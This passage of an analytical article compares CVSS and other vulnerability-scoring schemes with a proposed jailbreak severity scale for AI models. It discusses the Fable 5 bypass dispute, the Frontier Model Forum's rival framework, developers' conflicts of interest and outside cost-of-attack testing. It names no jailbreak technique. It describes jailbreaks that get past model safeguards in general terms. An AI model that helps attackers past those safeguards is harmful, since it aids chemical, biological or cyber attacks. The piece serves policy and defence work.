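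Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. Most vulnerabilities are never used in an attack, and the base score doesn't identify the ones that will be. Suppose a company has 100 vulnerabilities that score 9.8, each with a 0.1 percent chance of exploitation in the next month, and 100 that score 7.5, each with a 20 percent chance. A policy based on severity would start with the first group, which prevents 0.1 expected exploitations, even though fixing the second group would prevent 20.

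EPSS uses more than 1,400 features of a vulnerability to estimate the probability that it will be exploited, which CVSS doesn't measure. Organisations that follow EPSS can reportedly cover the same risk with an eighth of the work that CVSS-based strategies need. But a vulnerability gets the same EPSS score whether the affected machine stores a hospital's records or hosts a test page.

In 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Staff answer questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the fault, whether the machine is exposed to the internet and whether an attack can be automated. The answers determine how soon to act. A fault with a CVSS score of 7.5 might need immediate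 repair on a public server but could wait for routine maintenance on an isolated one.

The surge in new vulnerabilities has made severity ratings even less useful for choosing between them, because so many are now rated high or critical. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 CVEs with those ratings from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

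The CJS scale avoids some of these problems. It accounts for how easily attackers can obtain a technique, and its baseline considers outside conditions that a CVSS base score leaves out. But it doesn't record whether anyone is using the jailbreak in real attacks, or what the jailbroken model can do in a particular company. Resilient Cyber expects that customers will have to add that context themselves, and doubts that most will, given their record with CVSS.

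Developers could use their own decision tree. They might ask whether attackers already have the technique, whether it works on other companies' models, and whether a classifier can block it without blocking much ordinary work. The last question was the hardest for Fable 5, and its answer depends little on severity. Two CJS-3 jailbreaks might call for different responses if a narrow filter can stop one, but stopping the other would prevent thousands of programmers from debugging their code.

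A developer has far fewer serious jailbreaks to rank than a security department has CVEs. Anthropic's public bug bounty for Fable 5 found only two jailbreaks. With so few cases, nobody needs to reduce the assessment to one number, and the four axis scores are more useful than their sum. CVSS scores normally come with the analyst's answers attached, so outsiders can tell why EchoLeak has two different scores. If CJS assessors published their answers too, readers could see whether a low level reflected a small capability gain or only the secrecy of the technique.

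### Developers grading their own products

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with jailbreaks graded by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. At least three of Anthropic's four axes therefore have close counterparts in the Forum's system. Scoring capability gain requires a baseline, so the Forum now has a practical reason to settle the question it left open in 2025.

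The proposal brings in more of the industry. The Frontier Model Forum has listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members, so a shared scale could keep each of them from inventing its own. Zhipu AI is not on that list, although its GLM-5.3 helps set the baseline against which jailbreaks of the members' models would be judged.

The scale would also grade these companies' own products, and they benefit from low severity scores, which can mean less bad publicity, a smaller bounty and, after the events of June, a lower risk that the government takes a model off the market. Independent researchers already complain that developers dispute the severity of their findings. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies under evaluation will lack credibility, and would prefer OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI to run it. It considers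 AIVSS the most natural home. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so this preference is not neutral either. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as from NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency.

Software suppliers also grade their own products, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, but FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the scoring system, CVSS. Anyone with the public description of a fault can calculate a second score. Outsiders can rarely do this for a jailbreak because the developer usually keeps the prompt secret, often with good reason.

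Assessors may raise a provisional level but not lower it, which gives some protection because a company can't argue a high score down afterwards. The rule doesn't help if the company chooses low axis scores in the first place. Capability gain is the obvious axis to score low, because a zero there ends the scoring and the company also decides which other tools to use for comparison.

Anthropic replies that developers and governments need "consistent terms" for the risk of each jailbreak, and that no agreed framework exists. The Fable 5 dispute supports this. On the CJS scale, Anthropic's description of the bypass as "narrow" is a claim about breadth, while David Sacks's view that it was serious depends on how much it added to what attackers could already do. Officials who used the scale would at least have had to ask Anthropic for evidence of how much the bypass added, and Anthropic would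 have had to produce its comparison with other models before the shutdown instead of weeks later. Anthropic has also asked governments, academics and civil society for criticism of the draft.

A common language for severity doesn't require the developer to decide the final score. CNAS has proposed that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other models, which would give an independent measure of capability gain. The non-profit FAR.AI already publishes a different outside measurement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The group also tests models for several developers before release, so it is not entirely independent of the industry. Outside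 testers can estimate the cost of an attack without relying on the developer's view of how serious a jailbreak is, but that cost doesn't measure how much the model's answers would help an attacker.
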